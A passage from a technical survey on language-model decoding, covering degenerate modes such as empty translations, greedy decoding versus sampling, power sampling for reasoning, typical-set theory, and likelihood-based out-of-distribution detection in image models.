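If a simple sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the threshold is 10/30, so more than a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad translation to be the most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues suppose that the abstract of a scientific paper has 2^100 good versions. With 10 bad ones, the threshold is about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good one, although sampling produces a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts.

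Noise can also make the mode better than the samples. In one example, the data consists of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1/10 chance of a spelling error. Samples from a perfect model contain ten errors on average, but the mode contains none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. The paper gives the chance of an error-free sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance of an error in every word. The correct value is 0.9^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for 100 heads from the biased coin.

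Real training data does contain distractors. Yoshida found that about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament, have an empty English side. At that rate, the empty string is more probable than any single good translation once there are more than about 255 equally likely ones. Eight independent two-way choices of wording are enough to produce that many. Similarly, if copies of the source sentence make up 1% of the data, copying becomes the mode once a sentence has about 100 equally likely translations.

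An obvious objection is that Shi and colleagues removed the empty pairs and still got empty outputs. Yoshida accepts that such a model is in error but calls the error an understandable generalization. Europarl also contains translations that break off early, such as a German clause about song lyrics whose English version is only "And". A model trained on sentences that end abruptly after one word might reasonably assign some probability to a sentence with no words.

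This reply makes the noise explanation harder to test, because removing the empty pairs no longer counts against it. The effect of the separate end markers is also hard to explain by noise alone. They nearly eliminated empty outputs without further data cleaning, so the model's design must at least help turn abrupt endings into empty translations.

### Exact modes of language models

Yoshida and colleagues applied exact search to five models. One translates Chinese into English, and another is a version of GPT-2 that adds a final sentence to a short story. The third is LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The last two, Alpaca and Guanaco, are versions of LLaMA-7B with further training on instructions or conversations.

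| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 for stories | 1,571 | 28.7% | 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 16.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Guanaco | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The empty output was the mode for most of LLaMA-7B's prompts, although its probability was only about one in 9,000. In the translation model, longer inputs had empty modes more often, even though the probability of an empty output fell slightly. This follows from the noise argument, because a longer sentence has many more good translations, so each is less probable.

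The variety of good outputs matters more than their length. Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble for a prompt to recite the Declaration of Independence, but an empty output for a prompt to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University.

Alpaca also has the clearest example of a distractor that came from the data. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, its mode was a tag meaning "no output", which appears in only 28 of the 52,000 training examples. But noisy data does not explain every bad mode. The story data was much cleaner than translation data, and Yoshida and colleagues concede that the story model's empty modes are definitely model errors, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

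Nobody appears to have published exact modes for newer or larger language models. Recent work uses beam search instead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), for example, uses it to look for the most probable continuations of a fixed length. Beam search can miss the mode, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes, so it is unknown whether current chat models have empty modes.

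### Modes of a fixed length

If distractors merely hide the good outputs, excluding them should reveal a good mode underneath. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for conditional modes, meaning the most probable output among those with a stated property. For a length of L tokens, the conditional mode is

y* = argmax P(y | x, |y| = L)

where x is the input. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of four tokens was "Four people died". At 12 tokens it was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000.

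The conditional modes were mostly fluent. Of ten randomly selected sentences whose overall mode was empty, eight had a grammatical 12-token mode. All 30 randomly selected conditional modes from the story model were grammatical and relevant. None of these translations or stories got stuck in a loop, although Aboulalaâ treats repetitive text as a natural result of maximizing probability. Yoshida explains that loops trap methods that choose one step at a time. After 20 repetitions of a word, a 21st is very likely, but stopping becomes less and less likely, so the complete text has a low probability.

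This evidence covers only short texts. The search can rule out far fewer candidates when the length is fixed, so Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens, while the reference translations of those ten sentences had 25 to 35. Longer conditional modes could still be degenerate. Yoshida and colleagues also tested only whether the conditional modes were good, which does not show that they resemble the model's samples of the same length.

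For LLaMA-7B, blocking one degenerate output could leave another as the mode. When Yoshida and colleagues blocked the empty output, 17.2% of the modes were instead a LaTeX command that closes a block of code. They therefore trained a classifier to steer beam search towards outputs that a reward model would score highly. Human raters preferred the steered output in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary beam search output in 30.5%. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from better answers rather than from avoiding degenerate ones, because the reward model scored general quality.

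### Relation to the typical-set argument

The noise argument uses the same counting as the typical set. If M good outputs are equally likely, their entropy is H = log₂ M bits, and a single bad output becomes the mode once it makes up more than about 2^(−H) of the data. Each additional bit of entropy therefore roughly halves the noise needed. If a question has only one good answer, noise would have to make up more than half of the data.

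Noise and model error explain which unusual output is most probable, such as an empty translation. The large number of possible outputs does not explain this by itself. Without noise, equally likely good translations would all be modes, and they would look ordinary, like most series of fair coin tosses.

Yoshida and colleagues disagree with Eikema and Aziz about why the mode is a poor choice. Eikema and Aziz called it arbitrary because its probability is so low, but the fluent conditional modes were even less probable. Yoshida and colleagues would therefore keep searching for probable outputs and exclude the degenerate ones, whereas Eikema and Aziz would stop searching for the mode.

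The two sides agree on how to judge a model, since Yoshida also recommends drawing samples and measuring their statistics. A search for the mode can still help an auditor find rare, fixed outputs, such as Alpaca's tag, but it cannot show how often they occur. Yoshida points out that a refusal could be the mode even if the model refused only 1% of the time, because refusals have few wordings. An auditor who read only the mode would then wrongly report that the model refuses the request.

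## The view that decoding should seek high-probability outputs

The argument for seeking high-probability outputs is about their quality, not how well they represent the model's distribution. This argument is easiest to make for tasks with only a few good answers.

### Tasks with few valid outputs

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction. A sentence usually has many good translations but few good corrections. They measured this by counting the edits needed to turn one human answer into another for the same sentence, relative to the length of the answers. The translations differed much more than the corrections did.

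They then trained models of the same design for both tasks and widened the beam. Translation quality peaked when the beam held four partial outputs and then fell sharply, while correction quality levelled off at about ten. Exact search showed that beams wider than ten always found the correction model's mode, so the mode was about as good as anything a narrower beam found. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair.

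The correction model gave its best output an average probability of about 40%, so sampling from it would often return that output. Within each task, too, the more the human answers to a sentence differed, the less total probability the model gave its 100 best outputs, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.53.

Translation and correction differ in other ways too, since a corrected sentence mostly copies the input. Yoshida describes an experiment by Riley and Chiang (2022) that avoids this problem by using only translation. They trained models on source sentences with some of the text missing. Models given more of the source produced less repetition and fewer outputs of the wrong length.

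### Greedy decoding against sampling

For chat models, the choice is usually between greedy decoding and sampling. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the score of one greedy answer per question with the average score of 16 to 128 ancestral samples, for seven models on six benchmarks. The table shows three of the models' scores in per cent, with the greedy score first.

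| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| MixEval (short answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
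| AlpacaEval 2 (simpler open requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

Across the seven models, greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in 32 of the 42 comparisons and lower in nine, with one tie. Six of the nine were on AlpacaEval, where only Mistral-7B did better with greedy decoding. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its requests are easier and half of them ask for information. They had no explanation for why Llama-3-8B also did better with sampling on the multiple-choice questions.

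The number of valid outputs does not explain these results well. A programming problem has many correct solutions, yet greedy decoding helped most on HumanEval, where it gained 5 to 27 points. On multiple-choice questions, which have one correct answer each, the two methods usually scored within three points of each other. A likely reason is that a single wrong token can break a program, so an occasional improbable token does more damage in code than in a reply to an open request.

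Greedy decoding can make a model look better than its samples would, as beam search can in translation. For example, Llama-3-8B solved almost twice as many programming problems with greedy decoding as with sampling.

On one of the school mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was correct, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the classes end up costing more than $10 each. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. The answer is four, because $60 pays for six classes at $10 each. In its greedy answer, the model reached four by luck. It calculated that each class costs $6, then subtracted that 6 from the number of classes, ten.

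Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so their result may not extend to the reasoning models of 2026, which are trained heavily with reinforcement learning. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a small mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning. Lowering its temperature to 0.25 cut its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.2% to 41.2%, but made no difference on HumanEval. This is only one older model, but it shows that favouring probable tokens does not always help.

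### The power distribution

Greedy decoding favours probable tokens, which need not add up to a probable text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed favouring probable texts directly. Their power distribution raises the probability p(x) of each complete text x to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum runs over all possible texts x′. With α = 1, the formula gives the model's own distribution. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the mode.

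Sampling at a temperature of 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution, although both raise probabilities to the power α. Temperature applies the power to each next-token probability, which is already a sum over all the texts that could follow that token. The power distribution applies it to each text's probability before summing. It therefore gives more weight than temperature does to a token that leads to one very probable text, and less to a token that leads to many less probable ones.

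Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model answering 2 + 2. The model starts with a plan 40% of the time and guesses the other 60%. It answers correctly 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses. The table compares the model's own distribution with the distributions produced by a temperature of 0.25 and by an exponent of 4.

| Output | Model's own distribution | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
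|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Chance of a right answer | 71% | 74% | 86% |

The low temperature makes the model guess even more often, because guessing is the likelier first step, while the power distribution makes it plan more often, because planning leads to the most probable complete output.

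Ji and colleagues proved that the power distribution is the low-temperature distribution with a correction for what comes next. A token's correction is the sum of the probabilities of all its continuations, each raised to the power α. With α = 4, the correction is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 for planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 for guessing. Multiplying these by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴ gives 0.021 for planning and 0.017 for guessing, so planning has 55% of the total. The correction gives more weight to tokens whose continuations are predictable, whether or not those continuations are good.

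### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can compute the sum in the power distribution's formula for a real model, because it covers every possible text. Karan and Du avoid computing it by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. The sum is the same for both texts, so it cancels in the ratio.

Their sampler writes a text in blocks of 192 tokens. It drafts the first block from the model at a temperature of 1/α and then tries to improve the draft ten times. Each time, it picks a random position, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest. This gives a candidate x′ to replace the current text x. The sampler accepts the candidate with probability

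A = min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}

and otherwise keeps the current text. Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the sampler proposes some texts more readily than others. After ten attempts, the sampler drafts the next block and starts again, and later rewrites can reach back into earlier blocks.

The rule is simplest if the model rewrites the text at a temperature of 1. The second ratio then cancels one factor of p(x′)/p(x), which leaves [p(x′)/p(x)]^(α−1). With α = 4, the sampler always accepts a candidate that is more probable than the current text, and it accepts a candidate that is half as probable with probability 1/8. Accepting some less probable candidates lets the sampler move away from a text that no single rewrite can make more probable.

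With enough attempts, the samples follow the power distribution exactly, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Even with ten attempts per block, the method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH500 solution.

Many of these attempts achieve little. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a solution contains a few important decisions, such as which method of proof to use, followed by many tokens that carry them out. A random cut usually falls after the decisions and changes only details. Their version cuts where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, which suggests an important decision there. To check this, they rewrote solutions 16 times from various positions. The number of different final answers was 63% of the number of attempts after large jumps in entropy and 47%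 elsewhere. With Qwen2.5-7B, cutting at the jumps raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9%.

### Accuracy compared with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. They used an exponent of 4 for power sampling and trained the GRPO models only on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer.

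| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

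Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models. It also beat GRPO on programming, but this is less impressive because none of the GRPO models had been trained on programming, and Phi-3.5-mini got worse at it after GRPO. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounted for between 62% and 77% of power sampling's improvement in each row.

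The gains also depend on how accurate the ordinary samples are. Zhou and colleagues measured 35.9% for ordinary samples from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 14 points below Karan and Du's figure for the same model. With the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, they found that a low temperature raised accuracy from 58.5% to 77.3% and their sampler added only another three points.

Ji and colleagues developed a faster method that estimates the correction for each likely token from eight trial continuations. It solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 62.2% for Karan and Du's sampler. Both methods are meant to sample from the same distribution, so a gap this large suggests that at least one of them does so inaccurately. The results are therefore good evidence that these two samplers work well, but weaker evidence that exact sampling from the power distribution would.

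Other ways of using extra samples can work as well as Ji and colleagues' method. In their tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, majority voting over the final answers of 16 samples scored 78.9%, compared with 75.8% for their method. Keeping the most probable of 32 samples scored only 68.4%.

### How large the exponent should be

Accuracy peaks at an intermediate exponent rather than rising until the sampler returns the mode, so more probable texts are not always better. Karan and Du got their best results on MATH500 with an exponent of 4, and Ji and colleagues found that 4 and 5 beat both 1 and 8.

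Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out what decides this. Let P be the chance of a correct answer to a given question when the exponent is α. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)(L_correct − L_wrong)

where L_correct and L_wrong are the average log-probabilities that the model gives to correct and wrong outputs, taken over samples from the power distribution. A slightly larger exponent therefore helps only if the correct outputs are more probable on average than the wrong ones. This can change as the exponent grows, because the averages come to depend on the few most probable outputs of each kind.

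For example, suppose a question has three correct outputs with probability 0.2 each, one wrong output with probability 0.25, and 15 other wrong outputs with probability 0.01 each.

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 65% | 55% | 33% | 8% |

A small increase helps because it removes the 15 improbable mistakes, but a large one hurts because the mode is wrong. In the limit, the chance of a correct answer is 100% if the mode is correct and zero if it is wrong.

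Xiao and colleagues also found that the best exponent varied by question when they tried these five on 20 MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy peaked at 16 for one question, was already perfect at 2 for another, and peaked in between for others. Average accuracy was highest at 2, but it was still 13 percentage points lower than if each question had used its best exponent. At 4, it was 17 points lower. Twenty questions are too few to establish which exponent is best overall.

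Their remedy adjusts the exponent for each question. It raises the exponent if the answers the samples agree on tend to be more probable, and lowers it if they tend to be less probable. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 74.8% to 81.4% with this method. However, the method also takes a majority vote among up to 12 samples, while the 74.8% comes from single answers, so some of the gain may be due to the vote.

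A large exponent also brings back the problem of empty outputs. Suppose the empty output has a probability of 10⁻⁴, roughly its probability in LLaMA-7B, and no other output has a probability above 10⁻⁶. With an exponent of 4, the empty output has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶. The other outputs have a combined weight of at most (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so at least 99% of exact samples from the power distribution would be empty.

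Karan and Du's sampler did not favor short outputs. Its solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. To produce an empty output, it would have to resample from the first token and draw the end marker there, which a temperature of 0.25 makes extremely unlikely. Like beam search in translation, the sampler may give good results partly because it does not fully reach its target.

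### The best answer and the usual answer

Under some scoring rules, the highest-scoring output is unlike anything the model usually produces. Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large" at 100 places in a text and picks "big" 90% of the time. If a text's score is the number of places where it matches another text sampled from the same model, always writing "big" scores 90 on average, while a random sample scores only 82. The text that always uses "big" therefore scores best, even though a typical sample uses "large" about 10 times.

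Yoshida's example is a television with a damaged cable that adds random noise to every frame. A model that has learned the distribution of the next frame perfectly will include the noise, so a sampled frame looks as grainy as a real one. The most probable frame is clean. If the scene is certain and the score is the squared error in each pixel, the clean frame has half the average error of a sampled one, because a sampled frame adds its own noise to that of the real frame. A viewer would prefer the clean frame, but an engineer who saw only that frame would conclude that the cable was fine.

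The decoding method also affects which outputs are usual. In the 2 + 2 example, the model guesses in 60% of its ordinary outputs but in only 45% of its outputs under the power distribution. The 60% figure is correct for the model, and the 45% figure is correct for a product that uses power sampling.

Ji and colleagues warn that their method could strengthen a model's harmful tendencies as easily as its mathematical ability. Suppose a model gives one fixed harmful reply 1% of the time and otherwise chooses equally among 990 harmless replies. Under the power distribution with an exponent of 4, it would give the harmful reply 91% of the time, but an auditor who tested it with ancestral sampling would report a rate of 1%.

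## Whether the typical-set theorem applies to language and image models

Much of the case against the mode draws on Shannon's theorem that nearly all long sequences have an information content per symbol close to the entropy. Language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions about the source. A version of the theorem does hold for them, but it does not establish whether the mode is typical.

### The assumptions that language models break

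Shannon's theorem requires a source that is stationary and ergodic. A stationary source has the same statistics at every position, so a given phrase is as likely at the start of a sequence as in the middle. An ergodic source has the same statistics in all its long sequences. Under these conditions, the information content per symbol settles at one value for the whole source, the entropy rate, which defines the typical set.

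Most neural language models meet neither of the theorem's conditions, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) concede in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. The models are not stationary because the next token can depend on all the preceding text, however long it is. They are not ergodic because a text never restarts after its end marker. An entropy rate may therefore not exist, and without one the typical set has no formal definition. Meister and colleagues still use the typical set as an informal guide.

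An early choice that affects the rest of the output can also make the theorem fail. Suppose that a model recites a fixed poem in 10% of its outputs and writes a story in the other 90%. The first token determines which one it produces, and 100 more tokens follow. Each of these tokens is certain in the poem, while in a story each is a choice between two equally likely words. The poem carries 3.3 bits of information, or 0.03 bits per token, and every story carries 100.2 bits, or 0.99 per token. The average over all outputs is 0.90 bits per token, and no output is close to it. Real models make similar choices when they settle on a language or a format, or begin a refusal.

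### A theorem for each output's own path

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of the theorem that needs neither assumption. It uses an output's path entropy, which is the average entropy of the next-token distributions at the steps that output went through. Path entropy can differ from one output to another. As a sampled output grows longer, the probability that its information content per token is close to its path entropy approaches 1.

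For the proof, let Hₜ be the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t, and let sₜ be the information content of the token drawn there. By the definition of entropy, the expected value of sₜ, given the text so far, is Hₜ. The surplus Dₜ = sₜ − Hₜ therefore averages zero whatever came before it, which makes it uncorrelated with all earlier surpluses. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated numbers is the sum of their variances. If no token that the model can draw carries more than L bits, each variance is at most L², and the variance of the average surplus over n tokens is at most L²/n. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number strays far from its mean, then gives

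Pr(|D₁ + … + Dₙ|/n > ε) ≤ L²/(nε²)

for any margin ε > 0. The right side shrinks to zero as n grows, however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

This guarantee can require a very long text. In an example from Mudireddy and colleagues, the smallest token probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so L is about 33 bits. For a margin of 0.1 bits, the formula then guarantees nothing until the text has more than 110,000 tokens. In practice, much shorter texts come close to the path entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts of up to 10,240 tokens with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. In the runs they present, the information content per token stayed within two standard deviations of the path entropy. Some of the longest texts fitted the theorem even though they were repetitive or ungrammatical, so a text that is typical in this sense can still be badly written.

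In practice, outputs from one prompt may not differ much in how much information they carry. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which long outputs of equal length tended to carry similar amounts. If this holds generally, each combination of prompt and length has something close to the single value in Shannon's theorem. But the experiments covered only particular models, and a prompt that allowed either a poem or a story would break the pattern.

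Kao and colleagues study training methods that reward a chain of reasoning by the probability the model then gives to the correct answer. On two sets of hard questions, as the reasoning got longer, the rewards for reasoning that ended in a right answer became harder to tell apart from the rewards for reasoning that ended in a wrong one. They attribute this to the concentration of information content, but their proof also assumes something about how the leftover differences change when the answer is added.

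### What the path theorem implies about the mode

Mudireddy and colleagues call an output over-typical if its information content per token is below its path entropy by more than a fixed margin. The theorem implies that the combined probability of these outputs approaches zero as length grows. In one of their examples, a model with only two tokens repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The mode repeats one token throughout and has an information content of 0.15 bits per token, while every path has an entropy of 0.47 bits per token. These figures are the same as for the biased coin, even though each token depends on the one before.

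But the mode need not be over-typical. In the example of the poem and the stories, the mode is the poem. Its path entropy is about 0.005 bits per token and its information content is 0.03 bits per token. These values are close, as we would expect for a sample under the theorem. The poem appears one time in ten, but it is nothing like the other outputs.

Repetitive loops can pass in the same way. The most probable token at any step carries no more information than the average token there, so the total information in a greedy output never exceeds its path entropy. If every step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the greedy output falls short of its path entropy by 0.32 bits per token. In a loop where each repeated token has a probability of 99.9%, the shortfall drops to about 0.01 bits. A long loop can therefore look typical of its own path, although ordinary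 samples may rarely enter that path.

An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate both numbers for a greedy output. If the output is long, a large shortfall is a sign that sampling rarely produces outputs like it, but a small shortfall does not mean the output is representative. The theorem does not apply to the empty translations, because it concerns outputs that grow long and an empty translation contains a single token.

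Memorized books are a real example of over-typical text. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Llama 3.1 8B had a path entropy of only 0.11 bits per token and gave the book's next token an average probability of about 99%. The excerpt's information content was several standard deviations below even this low entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues note that at 99% per token, a sample would diverge from the book after about 100 tokens. At the same rate, a sample would match 1,000 tokens in a row about once in 23,000 attempts. Greedy decoding would reproduce the whole passage if the book's next token were the most probable one at every step, so it could recover memorized text that samples reproduce only in part.

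### Why many dimensions are not enough

Almost no samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie near its mode, but this result depends on the coordinates being independent as well as numerous. Suppose instead that each sample in d dimensions has a random direction, with all directions equally likely, and that its distance from the centre is the absolute value of a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance d. In one dimension this is the standard Gaussian. As d grows, the share of samples within √d/2 of the mode falls toward zero for the Gaussian but stays at about 38% for this second distribution.

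| Dimensions | Standard Gaussian | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 38% |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹³ % | 38% |

In the second distribution, a single random distance sets the scale of all the coordinates. The law of large numbers averages out independent variations but not this shared one, so the information content per dimension keeps a standard deviation of about 1.6 bits however many dimensions there are, and no narrow typical set forms. Photographs also have shared factors, such as contrast, which scales every pixel together. The number of pixels alone therefore does not determine how far an image model's samples lie from its mode.

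### How a change of coordinates moves the mode

The mode of a continuous distribution also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If z is another way of writing x, the two densities are related by

q(x) = r(z) |dz/dx|

where the last factor measures how much the change stretches or squeezes the space around each point. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, give the many-dimensional form, which some image models use to calculate the density of an image.

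For example, suppose that the natural logarithms of incomes in a country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the logarithm of $50,000. The density per unit of log income peaks at $50,000. Converting it to a density per dollar multiplies it by 1/x, where x is income. This favours low incomes, so the peak moves to $50,000/e, or about $18,400, even though the incomes are the same.

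Whether the centre of a Gaussian is its mode also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe each sample of a 100-dimensional Gaussian by its radius and direction, the density of the radius peaks at √99, or 9.95, in the middle of the shell where the samples lie. If we replace each coordinate with its percentile, the density becomes flat, so every point is a mode, and every point is typical because all have the same information content. The "most probable image" is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates, such as pixel brightness. The probability that a sample falls in a given region is the same in all coordinates.

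### The most probable text and the most probable answer

Texts are discrete, so rewriting each one in a different code does not change its probability or move the mode. Grouping texts by meaning does. The probability of an answer a is the sum over all the texts that express it:

P(a) = Σ p(y), over every text y whose answer is a

The most probable text may not give the most probable answer. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem correctly 60% of the time, and its correct solutions are spread evenly over 600 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.1%. The other 40% of the time, it gives the same wrong answer in one of ten short wordings, each with a probability of 4%. The mode is then a wrong solution, 40 times as probable as any correct one, even though the model gives the right answer more often than the wrong one.

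The majority vote used in self-consistency estimates the mode over answers. In this example, a vote among 25 samples picks the right answer 85% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98% of the time. Voting finds the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If the right answer had a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer had the remaining 60%, a 25-sample vote would be right only 15% of the time.

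For an auditor, the most common category of answer is much more informative than the most probable text, because a distribution over a few categories has little entropy. But the most common category depends on how the auditor defines the categories. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 40% of samples, gives partial help in 35% and gives full help in 25%. With these three categories, the most common response is refusal. If the auditor combines partial and full help, the most common response is help, at 60%. Reporting the share of every category avoids this problem.

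### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Image models gave researchers a practical reason to study typicality. Engineers want to detect inputs unlike a model's training data, and an obvious method is to flag images with a low likelihood (probability or density) under the model. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes how badly this can fail. When the image model Glow is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it assigns higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its own training images. Yet its samples never look like house numbers. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing assigned an all-black image the highest density of any tested input, but researchers never saw it generate one.

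Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the house numbers, like the centre of a Gaussian, had high density but lay outside the typical set. They therefore designed a test that flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The test estimates the model's entropy by averaging the information content of the training images, then measures how far the average for a batch of new images lies from that estimate. It flags the batch if this distance is greater than the distances for 99% of many comparison batches, which contain the same kind of images as the training set but were not used in training.

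The table shows how often the test flagged batches of unfamiliar images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, NotMNIST of letters and ImageNet of varied photographs. The PixelCNN model generates an image pixel by pixel.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
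| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, clothing | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. It worked well on the original puzzle, but a standard t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about equally well, flagging 44% of the pairs of house numbers. The results therefore show that the average likelihoods differ, but not why. The test is useless where the averages hardly differ, as with PixelCNN and the letters.

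### Whether model error explains the likelihoods better

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models assign the wrong likelihoods to the unfamiliar images. The typicality explanation requires house numbers to be possible draws from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10, with high density but a tiny total probability. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, because nobody would expect to see a house number even after infinitely many draws. If the true density of house numbers is zero, a perfect model would give them a likelihood of zero, and the simple test for low likelihood would detect them all.

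They also prove that the opposite assumption, that the two distributions overlap, has odd consequences. Under it, no test can separate the distributions perfectly, and a wrong model can detect house numbers better than a perfect one. Any test that reduces an image to one number will also fail to detect some distributions. For instance, a generator that always returned the same typical image would pass a test that measures the information content of one image at a time.

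Other work supports the role of model error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a fitted bell curve peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in many kinds of image. Laine and Tomlin fitted models to data from a known mixture of 20 Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. The models had the right form to learn the mixture exactly, but they used only about 12 clusters and filled some of the gaps between the real ones. Nearly all the real data lay in the learned typical sets, but only about 40% of the models' samples lay in the true typical set.

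*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), however, reports that a more general form of the typicality test works well on the earlier benchmarks. It concludes that the failures of likelihood are not "unequivocal evidence" of a badly fitted model. This is fair, but the test could also work with a badly fitted model, so its success does not show that the model fits well.

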